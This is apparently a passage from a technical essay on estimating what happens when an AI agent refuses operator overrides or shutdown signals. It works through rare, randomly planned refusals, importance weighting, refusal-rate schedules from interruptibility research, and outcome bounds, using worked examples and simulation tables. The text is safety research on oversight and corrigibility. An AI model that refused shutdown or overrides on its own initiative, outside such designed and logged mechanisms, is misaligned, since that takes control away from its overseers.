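Planned refusals can avoid this problem. If the random draw depends only on whether an override is routine or serious, recording 10,000 other details doesn't change the refusal probability. This is a good reason to set ε using a few broad categories. If the designers instead use a risk score calculated from everything the agent has seen, the refusal probability depends on all those details again and may be very close to zero for some overrides.

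### Dropping the serious overrides

The most common remedy is *trimming*, which removes situations with extreme probabilities from the analysis. According to Dorn, the usual rule of thumb keeps only cases with a probability between 10% and 90%. This rule comes from studies in which both treatments are common, and it would discard the company's entire log. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the company would keep the routine overrides and drop the serious ones, and the resulting estimate of 0.90, with a standard error of 0.01, would look excellent.

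However, 0.90 is the outcome of refusing a *routine* override. As an estimate of the outcome over all overrides, it is too high by 0.08. Dorn points out that this bias is the share of cases dropped times the difference between the dropped and remaining cases, here 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1). When Dorn reanalysed a medical dataset on right heart catheterisation, a procedure for critically ill patients, trimming removed 18% of the patients but barely changed the estimated increase in mortality, which was 5.8 percentage points with trimming and 6.1 without it. The change was small because the effect was not very different among the dropped patients. The company can't expect such a small difference, because its designers gave serious overrides a low refusal rate on the expectation that carrying on would be much worse there.

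Trimming may also leave very little data when the log records unplanned failures in great detail. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases left after trimming is at most the error rate of the best possible predictor of the action, divided by the cut-off. If a model could predict failures with one mistake in 10,000 overrides, a cut-off of 0.1% would leave at most 10% of the log.

Ma and Wang use trimming but still answer the original question. They lower the cut-off as the log grows, then estimate what the dropped cases would have contributed by fitting a curve to the outcomes of the refusals with the smallest probabilities. They warn that this correction can be unreliable when many of the probabilities are bunched at or near zero. The company's log has this problem, because a tenth of its overrides have a refusal probability of exactly 0.0001 and the rest are at 0.01.

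*Overlap weights* make the change gradual by counting each situation in proportion to ε(x)(1 − ε(x)), which is largest where refusing and obeying are equally likely. A refusal then has a weight of ε(1 − ε)/ε = 1 − ε, or 0.99 for a routine override and 0.9999 for a serious one. These weights are nearly equal, so the result is almost the same as the plain average of all refusals. Serious overrides make up 10% of the log but only about 0.1% of the new target, and the answer is again about 0.90.

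In medicine, this altered question can be worth asking because it focuses on patients whose doctors might reasonably have chosen either treatment. For a failsafe, it mostly describes the overrides that the designers were willing to let fail. Changing ε for serious overrides would change the answer even if the agent and its jobs stayed the same. A figure for routine overrides is still useful if the company labels it as one and reports serious overrides separately, even if all it can report for them is one refusal and a failed job.

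### Extrapolating from altered questions

Orihara, Komukai and Li (2026), in *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap*, use altered questions as a route back to the original one. Their method is called PET, short for "polynomial approximation and extrapolation to the target estimand". It counts each situation in proportion to

$$w_\beta(x) = \bigl[\varepsilon(x)\,(1 - \varepsilon(x))\bigr]^{\beta}$$

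With β = 0, every situation counts equally, as in the original question. With β = 1, the weights are overlap weights. Values in between are compromises. In the company's log, a serious refusal has about 100 times the weight of a routine one at β = 0, ten times at β = 0.5, and about the same weight at β = 1.

An analyst using PET takes three steps:

1. Estimate the answer for many values of β that are well above zero. Orihara and colleagues use 50 values, the lowest between 0.44 and 0.69 and the highest 0.99.
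2. Fit a polynomial of degree q to these answers as a function of β.
3. Extend the curve to β = 0 and read off the answer there.

Each altered answer is more stable than the original, so the extrapolated answer can be too. Orihara and colleagues automatically choose the highest degree q that keeps the estimated variance below a target, such as five sixths of the variance of standard weighting. This rule controls the variance but doesn't check whether the curve has the right shape.

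The method works if the true answers follow a polynomial of degree q closely enough that the extrapolation error shrinks faster than 1/√n. Orihara and colleagues acknowledge that we can't expect an exact polynomial in general, but argue that the error should often be small. Adding a model of the outcome doesn't remove this requirement, so a doubly robust version of PET still gives the wrong answer if the curve bends unexpectedly between the smallest β and zero.

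They tested PET in simulations with limited overlap, where about 20% of people received a treatment whose true average effect was 0.75. These results are from 2,000 simulated studies of 2,000 people each. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which includes bias and random variation.

| Method | Bias | Typical error | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weighting | 0.190 | 0.812 | 65.3% |
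| Overlap weights | 0.367 | 0.384 | 10.5% |
| Trimming | 0.416 | 0.437 | 12.8% |
| Ma and Wang's correction | 0.351 | 0.609 | 85.7% |
| PET | 0.088 | 0.436 | 92.2% |
| Doubly robust | 0.007 | 0.303 | 88.4% |
| Doubly robust PET | 0.023 | 0.237 | 91.0% |

PET nearly halves the typical error of standard weighting. Its typical error is about the same as trimming's and larger than that of overlap weights, but its intervals are far more trustworthy than those from either method. A good outcome model helped more than PET did, since the ordinary doubly robust estimate had a typical error of 0.303, compared with 0.436 for PET. Combining PET with the outcome model worked best.

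On real data, PET's results depended on the amount of overlap. For right heart catheterisation, where overlap was moderate, the estimated increase in mortality was between 5.3 and 5.5 percentage points whatever the degree of the polynomial. The other dataset, which covered 439 young people, of whom only 65 smoked, was used to estimate the effect of smoking on how much air they could breathe out. The estimate was −0.080 with a straight line and −0.198 with a polynomial of degree 4. Orihara and colleagues recommend trying several degrees and starting values. This would reveal such disagreements but wouldn't show which estimate is right.

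The company's log is a much harder case because the agent refuses less than 1% of overrides. Suppose the company knew the altered answers exactly. At β = 0.44, serious overrides make up 1.4% of the target and the answer is 0.888. At β = 0.99, they make up 0.1% and the answer is 0.899. A straight line fitted to the answers in this range reaches 0.88 at β = 0, and a polynomial of degree 4 reaches 0.83. The true value is 0.82. Getting close requires a high degree, but a high degree also magnifies any random error in the altered answers. In the 37% of logs with no serious refusals, every altered answer comes from routine jobs alone and is about 0.90, so the fitted curve is flat and PET's answer is also 0.90.

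## Raising compliance towards certainty during training

The company's refusal rates have stayed fixed so far. Under Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the refusal rate falls towards zero while the agent learns, so the agent is less likely to refuse each new override than the last. Whether it can still learn what happens when it refuses depends on how fast the rate falls.

Let εₙ be the refusal rate at the nth override. The expected number of refusals in N overrides is ε₁ + … + ε_N. If this sum levels off as N grows, the agent refuses only finitely many times, and its estimate eventually stops improving. If the sum grows without limit and the draws are independent, the refusals never stop. Both results follow from the Borel–Cantelli lemmas.

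### Schedules that keep every action in play

Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules. The first counts visits to each state separately. On the nth visit, compliance is θ = 1 − c′/√n, so the refusal rate is c′/√n, where c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent also explores: with probability c/√n it picks one of its m actions at random instead of the one with the highest estimate. Even if an operator sends an override on every visit, the agent takes any given action on the nth visit with a probability of at least

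$$\frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}$$

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent tries every action in that state infinitely often. If the agent can get from any state to any other, it therefore also visits every state infinitely often.

An action that is tried infinitely often can still be tried rarely. With two actions and c = c′ = 1, the formula guarantees only about seven tries of each action in the first million visits. The agent refuses about 2,000 overrides in those visits, but nearly always takes the action it already favours when it does. It therefore sees about 2,000 results of carrying on if it favours carrying on, but may see only seven if it wrongly believes that carrying on is bad.

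The second schedule uses one clock for all states. At time step t, the refusal rate and the exploration rate are both proportional to 1/log t (all logarithms here are natural). These rates fall much more slowly than in the first schedule, because the agent may have to get past several overrides in a row to reach a particular state. Let M be the largest average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Orseau and Armstrong show that the probability of reaching a given state within 2M steps and then taking a given action there is at least a constant times 1/(log t)^(4M+2). The sum of these terms over t grows without limit for any M, because t eventually grows faster than any power of log t. With 1/√t in place of 1/log t, the terms would be 1/t^(2M+1). Their sum would be finite, so the argument would fail.

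Q-learning's estimates converge if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the rewards are bounded, and the size of each update shrinks at a suitable rate. The schedule for θ only has to preserve the first condition. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether convergence would still be guaranteed if θ rose faster.

Orseau and Armstrong also consider an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. This agent needs to refuse overrides more often, because it explores in long bursts and can rule out a wrong model of the world only if no override cuts the burst short. In the original design, a burst starts at step t with probability 1/t. The refusal rate could then fall only as fast as 1/log log t, which is still 38% after a million steps. They call this "unsatisfyingly slow" and make the bursts more frequent, in proportion to 1/√t, which allows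 a refusal rate of 1/log t.

Groups of agents face a similar difficulty, because some combinations of actions occur only if every agent refuses at once. If each agent refuses with probability 1/log t, the chance that five agents all refuse at the millionth step is about two in a million. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a 1/log t schedule is slow enough for groups too. They call it "really slow" but note that it covers the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. They expect a faster schedule would work in practice.

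### Why importance weighting needs a slower fall

Trying every action infinitely often is enough for Q-learning but not for importance weighting. Armstrong proves this with a small example in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*. In each episode, the agent reaches a state with two actions, a, which earns −1, and b, which earns −3. Its ordinary policy picks each with probability one half, and so has a value of −2. An override always directs the agent to take b, and the agent refuses with probability 1/(n log n) in episode n.

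In episode n, the agent takes action a only if it refuses and then picks a, which happens with probability 1/(2n log n). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent never stops taking a. But the sum grows so slowly that the agent is expected to take a only about 1.7 times in the first million episodes.

When the agent does take a, the importance weight is n log n, or about 13.8 million in the millionth episode. Ordinary weighting divides the weighted total by the number of episodes, so this one result lowers the estimate by 13.8. The episodes with b have weights of about one half and contribute another −1.5, which brings the estimate to about −15.3, although the worst possible result is −3. As more episodes with b follow, the estimate climbs back towards −1.5 until the agent takes a again, with an even larger weight.

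Self-normalising keeps the estimate between −3 and −1 but doesn't make it converge. If the agent takes a in the millionth episode, the estimate becomes about −1.07, because that one result outweighs all the others. The estimate then drifts back towards −3. There is a 71% chance that the agent won't take a again before episode 10¹², and in that case the estimate will be almost exactly −3 by then. Both methods therefore keep swinging past the correct answer of −2, however long the agent runs. Armstrong notes that a refusal rate of 1/n also prevents convergence, though this is harder to prove.

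Keeping an average for each action solves the same problem as soon as the agent has taken a once. The agent then knows that a earns −1, that b earns −3, and that its ordinary policy picks each half the time, so it can calculate that this policy earns (−1 − 3)/2 = −2 on average. If the results were noisy, the agent would need many tries of a, but the average would still converge, because its error depends on the number of tries, not how long they took to collect. With importance weighting, each refusal stands for more obeyed overrides as refusals become rarer.

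The per-action average assumes that the agent meets the same state repeatedly and that the state contains everything relevant to what follows. Weighting doesn't need this assumption. A warehouse robot that observes only "rain" or "no rain" may come close to satisfying it, but a programming agent that never sees the same job twice does not.

### How slow is slow enough

Armstrong also proves that weighting works if the refusal rate falls slowly enough. Besides requiring that the rate eventually stops rising, and that the policy under evaluation has some chance of reaching every state and action, the theorem needs a constant κ > 0 such that, for all large n,

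$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon_n}\right)^{\sqrt{\log n}} < n^{1-\kappa}$$

Here n is the episode number. Taking logarithms shows that εₙ has to stay above roughly e^(−√log n), which is 2.4% at the millionth episode and 0.5% at episode 10¹². So εₙ can fall as 1/log n but not as fast as 1/√n.

The unusual exponent comes from episodes with several overrides. The weights within an episode multiply, and episodes may have no maximum length. Armstrong's proof splits the episodes at about √(log n) steps. Longer episodes are rare enough that leaving them out hardly changes the average. The variance from shorter episodes is at most about (1/εₙ)^√(log n) divided by a little less than n, and the condition makes this shrink to zero.

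The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If each job has exactly one override, weighting also converges when the chance of refusing it in job n is 1/√n. With two overrides per job and independent draws, the chance of refusing both in job n is 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and the weighted estimate of what happens after refusing both does not converge.

An estimate may have no standard error even when it converges. Suppose the warehouse robot makes repeated trips in the rain, and the operator sends a shutdown signal on each one. If the robot refuses, it delivers a box 70% of the time and otherwise breaks down, which ends the episode. A robot that always refused would deliver 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 boxes on average before breaking down.

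At a refusal rate of 1%, each additional delivery makes an episode 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 times as likely but multiplies the square of its weight by 10,000. Its contribution to the variance therefore grows about 70-fold each time, and the variance is infinite. Armstrong shows that this happens whenever the refusal rate is no higher than the chance of coming round again, here 70%. At any fixed rate the weighted estimate still converges, because its average is finite. But a standard error calculated from the log would be meaningless, because the true standard error is infinite.

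The draws also have to be independent. In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent refuses at each of two points half the time but never at both in the same episode, so its log never shows what happens if it refuses twice. A designer might impose such a rule for safety, to prevent several planned refusals in one job. The log then can't show what happens if the agent refuses every override, even if the refusal rate never falls.

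### Three schedules after a million overrides

The next table compares three schedules. The figures are calculated for a single decision and are not results from any of the papers. They assume that each job has one override and that a refusal is equally likely to lead to a result of 0 or 1, so σ = 0.5.

| Refusal rate at the nth override | Rate after a million | Expected refusals | Standard error, direct estimate | Standard error, weighted estimate |
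|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/log n | 7.2% | 78,600 | 0.0018 | 0.0025 |
| 1/√n | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 1/n | 0.0001% | 14 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The first schedule gives an excellent estimate, but the agent still refuses 7.2% of overrides. Reducing that rate to 1% would take e¹⁰⁰ overrides, or about 10⁴³.

The 1/n schedule has the opposite problem. The direct estimate converges, but a standard error of 0.05 requires 100 refusals, and the expected number doesn't reach 100 until about 10⁴³ overrides. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.50 after any number of overrides. A refusal at override n has a weight of n, which cancels the division by n overrides, so one passing job raises the estimate by 1. If no refusal follows, the estimate halves by the time the log doubles in length, and the chance of no refusals in that time is one half.

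If the refusal rate falls faster still, so that its sum over all overrides is finite, no method can give a convergent estimate. Suppose the designers start at 10% and halve the rate after every 1,000 overrides. The expected total is 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 refusals, however long the agent runs, and the standard error never gets much below 0.035.

But an accuracy of 0.035 may be all the company needs. After 10,000 overrides, this schedule has produced almost all of its 200 refusals, and the refusal rate has fallen to 0.01%. The 1/√n schedule also produces about 200 refusals in 10,000 overrides, but its refusal rate is still 1% at the end. A proof of convergence describes the result after unlimited time, and a designer with a fixed accuracy target can do better by collecting the necessary refusals and then stopping.

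### When the outcome changes during training

The direct estimate keeps its advantage only if the outcome of refusing stays the same, because most refusals come early when the refusal rate falls during training. If the agent refuses the nth override with probability 1/√n, half of the refusals in any log come from its first quarter. With probability 1/n, about half of the refusals in a million overrides come from the first thousand.

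Suppose the company's agent improves during training, so that 50% of refused jobs would pass in the first half of the log and 90% in the second. The true average is 0.7. If the agent refuses the nth of a million overrides with probability 1/√n, 71% of the refusals come from the first half, so the direct estimate is about 0.62. Its standard error of about 0.011 does not reflect this bias. Importance weighting gives the late refusals larger weights and is right on average, with a standard error of about 0.022.

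*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (Li and Zhao, 2026) covers such cases. It treats the results of obeying and refusing each override as fixed and only the draws as random, so the jobs don't have to resemble one another over time. The weighted estimate is then unbiased for the average over all the overrides in the log. If the refusal rate follows a schedule set in advance and the outcomes are bounded, the paper's conditions for the estimate's distribution to approach a bell curve hold when the largest weight grows more slowly than √n. A refusal rate of 1/log n meets this requirement, but 1/√n narrowly fails it.

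An analyst who expects the outcome to change needs to use weighting, which requires a slower schedule. If the change is gradual, the company could also calculate a direct estimate for each month, but under a schedule that reduces refusals over time, the later months would contain few of them.

### When bad results reduce later refusals

A designer who sees a refusal go badly will want to lower the refusal rate. Doing so is sensible for safety, but it makes the average measured outcome of refusals too low.

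Suppose that each time an agent refuses an override, the result is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the first result is 1, the designers let the agent refuse the next override too. If it is 0, they allow a second refusal with a probability of only 10%. The average result is 0.75 in logs that begin with a 1 and about 0.03 in logs that begin with a 0, so the overall average is 0.39, although the true value is 0.5. The average is too low because later data correct good luck more often than bad luck. The same imbalance makes a reward-maximising agent too pessimistic about refusing.

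Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this downward bias occurs under broad conditions whenever good results lead to more sampling. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that it affects several standard rules for choosing actions, including Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. Across 10,000 simulations with three actions worth 1, 2 and 3 on average, the average recorded for every action after 200 tries was too low.

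Refusals drawn on a schedule fixed in advance don't have this bias, because the number of refusals doesn't depend on their results. Orseau and Armstrong's agent also refuses on a schedule that doesn't depend on results, but it can still be biased because, after refusing, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A few bad results from carrying on will therefore make it try something else. The bias eventually disappears because the agent keeps trying every action, but with seven tries in a million visits this could take a very long time.

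Importance weighting removes the bias if the log records the probability of each refusal. In the two-override example, a second refusal after a bad result has a weight of 10, and the weighted estimate averages exactly 0.5. But one time in forty, that second refusal has a result of 1 and the estimate is 5, even though results only range from 0 to 1. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, find the same trade-off in a trial of two equally good treatments. The trial splits patients evenly at first, then gives 90% of later patients the treatment that looks better. The plain average is biased downward, while the weighted estimate is unbiased but doesn't follow a bell curve, even with a million patients.

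### Adaptive weighting

Hadad and colleagues reduce the influence of the overrides with the largest importance weights. They start from the doubly robust estimate, in which override i contributes a prediction plus a weighted correction, Γᵢ. Instead of counting every contribution equally, they give each an *evaluation weight* hᵢ:

$$\hat{m}_h = \frac{\sum_i h_i\,\Gamma_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

The prediction uses only earlier data. If it is accurate, Γᵢ has a variance of about σ²/εᵢ, so contributions made at a low refusal rate are noisier. Choosing hᵢ proportional to √εᵢ makes each override add the same variance, so the estimate is approximately normally distributed when the log is large.

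Choosing hᵢ proportional to εᵢ gives the smallest variance. With a prediction of 0, the εᵢ cancels the importance weight, leaving the sum of the refused results divided by the expected number of refusals, which is nearly the plain average. Hadad and colleagues approximate the weights hᵢ, because calculating them exactly requires the refusal probabilities for the rest of the experiment, which depend on future results. A company with a fixed schedule knows all the probabilities in advance, and if its outcomes are stable, it can use the plain average instead of this procedure.

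Their guarantee requires the refusal rate at override t to stay above a constant times 1/t^α, for some α below 1. This permits 1/log t and 1/√t but excludes 1/t. At that excluded rate, with σ = 0.5 and perfect predictions, the √εᵢ weights give a standard error of 0.25 after a million overrides, and it stays at 0.25 however many more follow. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of weights helps if the agent refuses only finitely often.

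Simulations tested the method with three actions, using Thompson sampling that gave each action a probability of at least 1/(3t^0.7). When the actions differed clearly in value, the worst one received only about 50 of 100,000 tries. Intervals from adaptive weighting still contained the true value about as often as they should. The doubly robust estimate without evaluation weights was unbiased but had a much larger typical error. The plain average often had the smallest typical error, especially when the differences were clear, but its ordinary intervals missed the true value far too often when the differences were small or absent. An analyst who wants only a best guess may therefore prefer the plain average even when it is biased.

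*Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (Zhan, Hadad and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to agents whose action probabilities depend on the situation. This matters when the refusal rate falls faster for some overrides than for others. Suppose the company refuses 1% of all overrides in the first half of its log. In the second half, it still refuses 1% of routine overrides but only 0.01% of serious ones, which make up a tenth of the total. The average of 1/ε rises from 100 to 1,090. If the weights depend only on time, each override in the second half then counts about 9% as much as one in the first, even though the refusal rate for routine overrides hasn't changed. With separate weights for each kind of situation, late routine overrides keep their full weight and late serious ones get 1% of it.

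Zhan and colleagues prove that their estimates converge if the refusal rate in every situation stays above a constant times 1/t^α, with α below one half. A refusal rate that falls as 1/√t narrowly fails this condition. They also assume that situations and outcomes follow the same distribution throughout, so down-weighting the late overrides would not be safe for an agent that improves during training.

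Later work has loosened some of these conditions but still requires the minimum probability to fall slowly. *Kernel Treatment Effects with Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) assumes a minimum of 1/t^α with α below 1, but its main theorem requires α below one third. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) allows the minimum to fall over time even when the analyst's model of the outcome is wrong.

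### Gathering refusals early

Hudson's corrigibility transformation needs refusals for a different reason. It makes the agent's reward depend on a prediction about refusing, and training the agent to accept removes the data that prediction is based on.

One of Hudson's solutions is for the training system to carry out the agent's choice to accept only with some probability, which changes during training. The agent can then learn to choose acceptance while still seeing what refusal leads to. Refusals that happen this way count as planned refusals. Hudson writes that the probability of accepting "decreases" during training, but this is presumably a slip, since the aim is an agent that accepts.

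The other technique is the refusal-only practice at the start of the shutdown experiment. The practice episodes followed the best route to the goal, with or without a detour to the buttons, so the agent learned the value of refusing before it learned to accept.

The best route matters because the outcome of refusing depends on what the agent does next. An untrained robot that refuses a shutdown might drive into a wall, which would make refusal look worse than it would be for the trained robot. Hudson could avoid this problem because the grid was small enough to know the best route in advance. A company training a programming agent doesn't know the best way to do each job in advance. The outcomes of early refusals would reflect the agent's ability at that time, so the company would need some later refusals to check whether those results still apply.

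Hudson also warns that the agent may stop choosing to refuse altogether and suggests keeping a small probability of refusal to prevent this. The refusal rate then has a fixed minimum, so the agent never becomes fully compliant.

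## Extrapolating to overrides that are never refused

A company may decide that its most serious overrides must work every time, and set ε = 0 for them. The log then contains no refusals in those situations, which rules out importance weighting. PET doesn't help either, because it gives these situations a weight of zero in every average it extrapolates from. Econometricians call this an *identification* problem because, unlike sampling error, it doesn't shrink as the log grows.

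Any answer depends on an assumption about how overrides the agent never refuses relate to those it sometimes refuses. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible answers, a trade-off that Manski (2026) calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

Suppose the programming company scores each override for severity, from 0 for harmless to 1 for most dangerous, and every severity is equally common. It draws planned refusals only at severities up to 0.6. When the agent refuses, the share of jobs that pass their tests falls linearly from 0.80 at severity 0 to 0.50 at severity 0.6. When it obeys, the share is 0.80 at every severity. Assume the log is large enough to ignore sampling error. The company wants to know what share of jobs would pass if the agent refused at severity 0.9, and what share would pass if it refused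 every override.

Khan and colleagues split the average into a part that the log reveals and a part that it doesn't. With r(x) as the average result of refusing in situation x,

$$m = E\bigl[r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\varepsilon(x) > 0\}\bigr] + E\bigl[r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\varepsilon(x) = 0\}\bigr]$$

The known part of the overall average is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39, because 60% of overrides have refusals and their average outcome is 0.65. The other 40% could add anything from 0 to 0.40.

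### Bounds from the range of outcomes

The weakest useful assumption is that outcomes lie between a known minimum ℓ and a known maximum u. If p₀ is the share of overrides that the agent never refuses, then

$$E\bigl[r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\varepsilon(x) > 0\}\bigr] + \ell\,p_0 \;\le\; m \;\le\; E\bigl[r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\varepsilon(x) > 0\}\bigr] + u\,p_0$$

The company's average therefore lies between 0.39 and 0.79. Obeying gives 0.80, so it is better on average, even if only slightly, whatever happens above severity 0.6. At severity 0.9, the bounds are still 0 and 1, as they were before the company collected any data.

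Statisticians have long objected to the width of such bounds. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case analysis for survey non-response in 1954, but Cochran later dismissed the bounds it produced as too wide to be useful. Manski, who developed the modern version from 1989, replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data and a credible assumption can support.

Planned refusals make the range much narrower. Suppose a log had only unplanned failures to obey, with unknown causes, for 1% of overrides. If 90% of the refused jobs passed, the bounds would run from 0.009 to 0.999, because the worst case would have to cover every obeyed override. When random draws decide the refusals, the worst case covers only the situations where no draw could lead to a refusal.

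*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) also applies the worst case to actions whose probability is positive but tiny. The analyst picks a threshold c and treats every override with a refusal probability of c or less as though the agent never refused it. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, the distance between the bounds is the share of such overrides. Raising c widens the bounds but removes the refusals with the largest weights, which reduces sampling error.

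In the earlier log with no serious refusals, self-normalised weighting gave a 95% interval from 0.88 to 0.92, which missed the true value of 0.82. With a threshold of 0.1%, the serious overrides, which are a tenth of the total, count as never refused. The bounds are then 0.81 and 0.91, and they widen to about 0.79 and 0.93 after allowing for sampling error.

Susmann and colleagues compared their bounds with doubly robust intervals in simulations where about a tenth of the cases had extreme treatment probabilities and the true effect was 0.227. They first looked at 5,000 datasets, each with 100 cases and at least one importance weight above 100. The doubly robust intervals had an average width of 1.90, where a width of 2 would cover every possible effect, and excluded zero in only 3% of the datasets. The bounds had an average width of 0.46 and excluded zero in 49% of them.

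In datasets that Susmann and colleagues did not select for extreme weights, the doubly robust intervals excluded zero 51% of the time at 100 cases, compared with 34% for the bounds. The doubly robust figure rose to 78% at 250 cases but fell to 57% at 1,000, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain an extreme weight. At 1,000 cases, the bounds excluded zero in practically every dataset. Susmann and colleagues also let the analyst try many thresholds and report the narrowest interval. This requires a slightly larger multiple of the standard error, about 2.1 instead of 1.96 when they tried 162 settings.

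These bounds hold only if the assumed range is correct. If a deleted database cancels out 1,000 passing jobs, ℓ is −1,000 instead of 0, and the lower bound on the earlier log's average falls from 0.81 to about −99. The bounds are then so wide that they give almost no information about whether refusing is acceptable.

For jobs with several overrides, Manski's bound can be extended to sequences of actions. But *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) points out that the extended bound can use only what the analyst knew at the start. It can therefore bound the average result of refusing every override in jobs that began in a certain way, but not the result for jobs in which the agent has already refused once and is now about to delete something.

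### Assuming that outcomes worsen with severity

The company may be willing to assume that refusing a more severe override never has a better average outcome than refusing a less severe one. The outcome at any severity x is then at most the lowest outcome the log shows at a lower severity:

$$\ell \;\le\; r(x) \;\le\; \min_{x' \le x,\ \varepsilon(x') > 0} r(x')$$

At severity 0.9, this gives a range of 0 to 0.50. The average over all overrides is between 0.39 and 0.59. Obeying is now better than refusing by at least 0.30 at severity 0.9, although the agent has never refused at that severity.

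The assumption gives only an upper limit because the unknown situations lie beyond the end of the data. Drug trials often have data on both sides of an untested dose. Manski (2023), in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, assumes that a higher dose never increases the risk of disease and never reduces the risk of side effects. If 50% of patients fall ill with no drug and 30% with a double dose, then between 30% and 50% would fall ill with an untested single dose. A company could get both an upper and a lower limit by allowing a few refusals at severity 1, but those are the overrides it least wants to fail.

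Monotonicity fails if the severity score doesn't rank overrides by how badly refusal would turn out. For example, operators might send the most severe signal on slight suspicion when an agent touches a payment system. Most of those jobs might have ended well had the agent refused, so the true outcome at severity 0.9 could be above 0.50.

Another monotonicity assumption, this one about the action, is that refusing is never better than obeying for any job. According to the review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), assumptions of this type let the analyst use the results of both actions to bound either one. The 0.80 from obeyed overrides becomes an upper limit on the result of refusing at severity 0.9. However, an overseer who adopts this assumption can learn only how much good an override did, not whether it did harm, because the assumption rules out harm in advance.

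Monotonicity assumptions are often more informative when combined. Using wage data, Manski and Pepper found in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling* that assuming average wages never fall as an aptitude score rises revealed little by itself. Adding two more monotonicity assumptions gave fairly tight bounds on the returns to schooling.

### Limiting how fast outcomes can change

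Khan and colleagues express their assumption of gradual change as a steepness limit L, the most that the average outcome can change per unit of distance d between two situations:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,d(x, x')$$

Each situation with refusals then puts limits on every situation without them. The bounds for situation x are the tightest of these limits, cut off at the ends of the range:

$$\max\Bigl\{\ell,\ \max_{j:\,\varepsilon(x_j) > 0} \bigl[\hat r(x_j) - L\,d(x, x_j)\bigr]\Bigr\} \;\le\; r(x) \;\le\; \min\Bigl\{u,\ \min_{j:\,\varepsilon(x_j) > 0} \bigl[\hat r(x_j) + L\,d(x, x_j)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

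Here r̂ is a model fitted only where the log has refusals. The nearest situation to severity 0.9 with logged refusals has severity 0.6, so the distance is 0.3. With L = 1, the bounds are 0.50 ± 0.30, or 0.20 to 0.80. With L = 0.5, they are 0.35 to 0.65. Assuming monotonicity as well as L = 1 gives 0.20 to 0.50.

This short formula is enough even though the limit also applies between pairs of situations that both lack refusals. Khan and colleagues show that those extra constraints never change the result. Going from severity 0.6 to 0.9 by way of 0.7 can't be shorter than going directly, so the limit that passes through 0.7 is never tighter than the direct one. For 10,000 situations, the formula takes on the order of 10⁸ operations, while a general-purpose solver could need 10²⁰ in the worst case. The shortcut doesn't work in general once the analyst adds monotonicity.

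They tested the bounds on a dataset of yeast proteins for which they knew the true value. The logging policy chose among four classes but never chose one that a fitted model gave a probability below 5%. The target policy sometimes chose such classes. With the limit L set to 1, the fitted model was steeper than the limit in every sample of 3,000 cases or more, so no answer satisfied the assumption. With limits of 3 to 5, the bounds contained the true value, to within 0.01, about 65% to 71% of the time with 1,000 cases and 97% to 98% of the time with 10,000.

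The shortfall with 1,000 cases came partly from sampling error, which the bounds don't account for. Even the range alone, which is correct by construction in this test, contained the answer only 75% of the time. The limits that worked were also weak. With L = 5, two proteins put no constraint on each other if they differ by 0.2 on one of the eight measurements, each of which runs from 0 to 1.

The method needs more data when it uses more measurements. With d measurements, the typical error in estimating the bounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/(d+2)). Halving the error takes about 8 times as much data for a single severity score and about 1,000 times as much for eight measurements. Khan and colleagues prove that no method can do much better under the same assumption. In a log with thousands of details about each job, most jobs would be so far apart that the steepness limit would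 hardly narrow the range. The company therefore has to choose a few measurements on which it believes outcomes change gradually.

Sometimes there is no natural measure of distance. *Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups* (2022) uses *bounded-variation* assumptions, which directly limit how far two averages can differ. For example, the company could assume that the average outcome of refusing an override about deleting data is within 0.3 of the average for refusing one about overwriting it. The paper recommends such assumptions because the bounds from trial reports alone were typically wide, and it warns against using loose extrapolation to avoid wide bounds.

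### Fitting a model and extending it

A fitted model gives a single number. The line through the company's refusals is r̂(x) = 0.80 − 0.5x, which predicts 0.35 at severity 0.9 and an average of 0.55 over all overrides. That 0.35 is also the lower bound for L = 0.5, because extending the line means assuming that outcomes keep falling as fast as they did in the log. A curve that followed the same line up to severity 0.6 and then flattened would fit the log equally well and predict 0.50. Manski argues that a fitted dose-response curve is valuable if the analyst knows the model is correct, and that its value is otherwise an illusion.

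Now suppose that above severity 0.8 the agent is usually about to do something nobody can undo, and the outcome of refusing drops to 0.05. The log would be the same. The next table compares each answer with the truth in that case, assuming outcomes follow the line up to severity 0.8.

| Assumption | Refusing at severity 0.9 | Refusing every override |
|---|---|---|
| Range of outcomes only | 0 to 1 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
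| Outcomes never improve with severity | 0 to 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.59 |
| Steepness limit of 1 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.51 to 0.67 |
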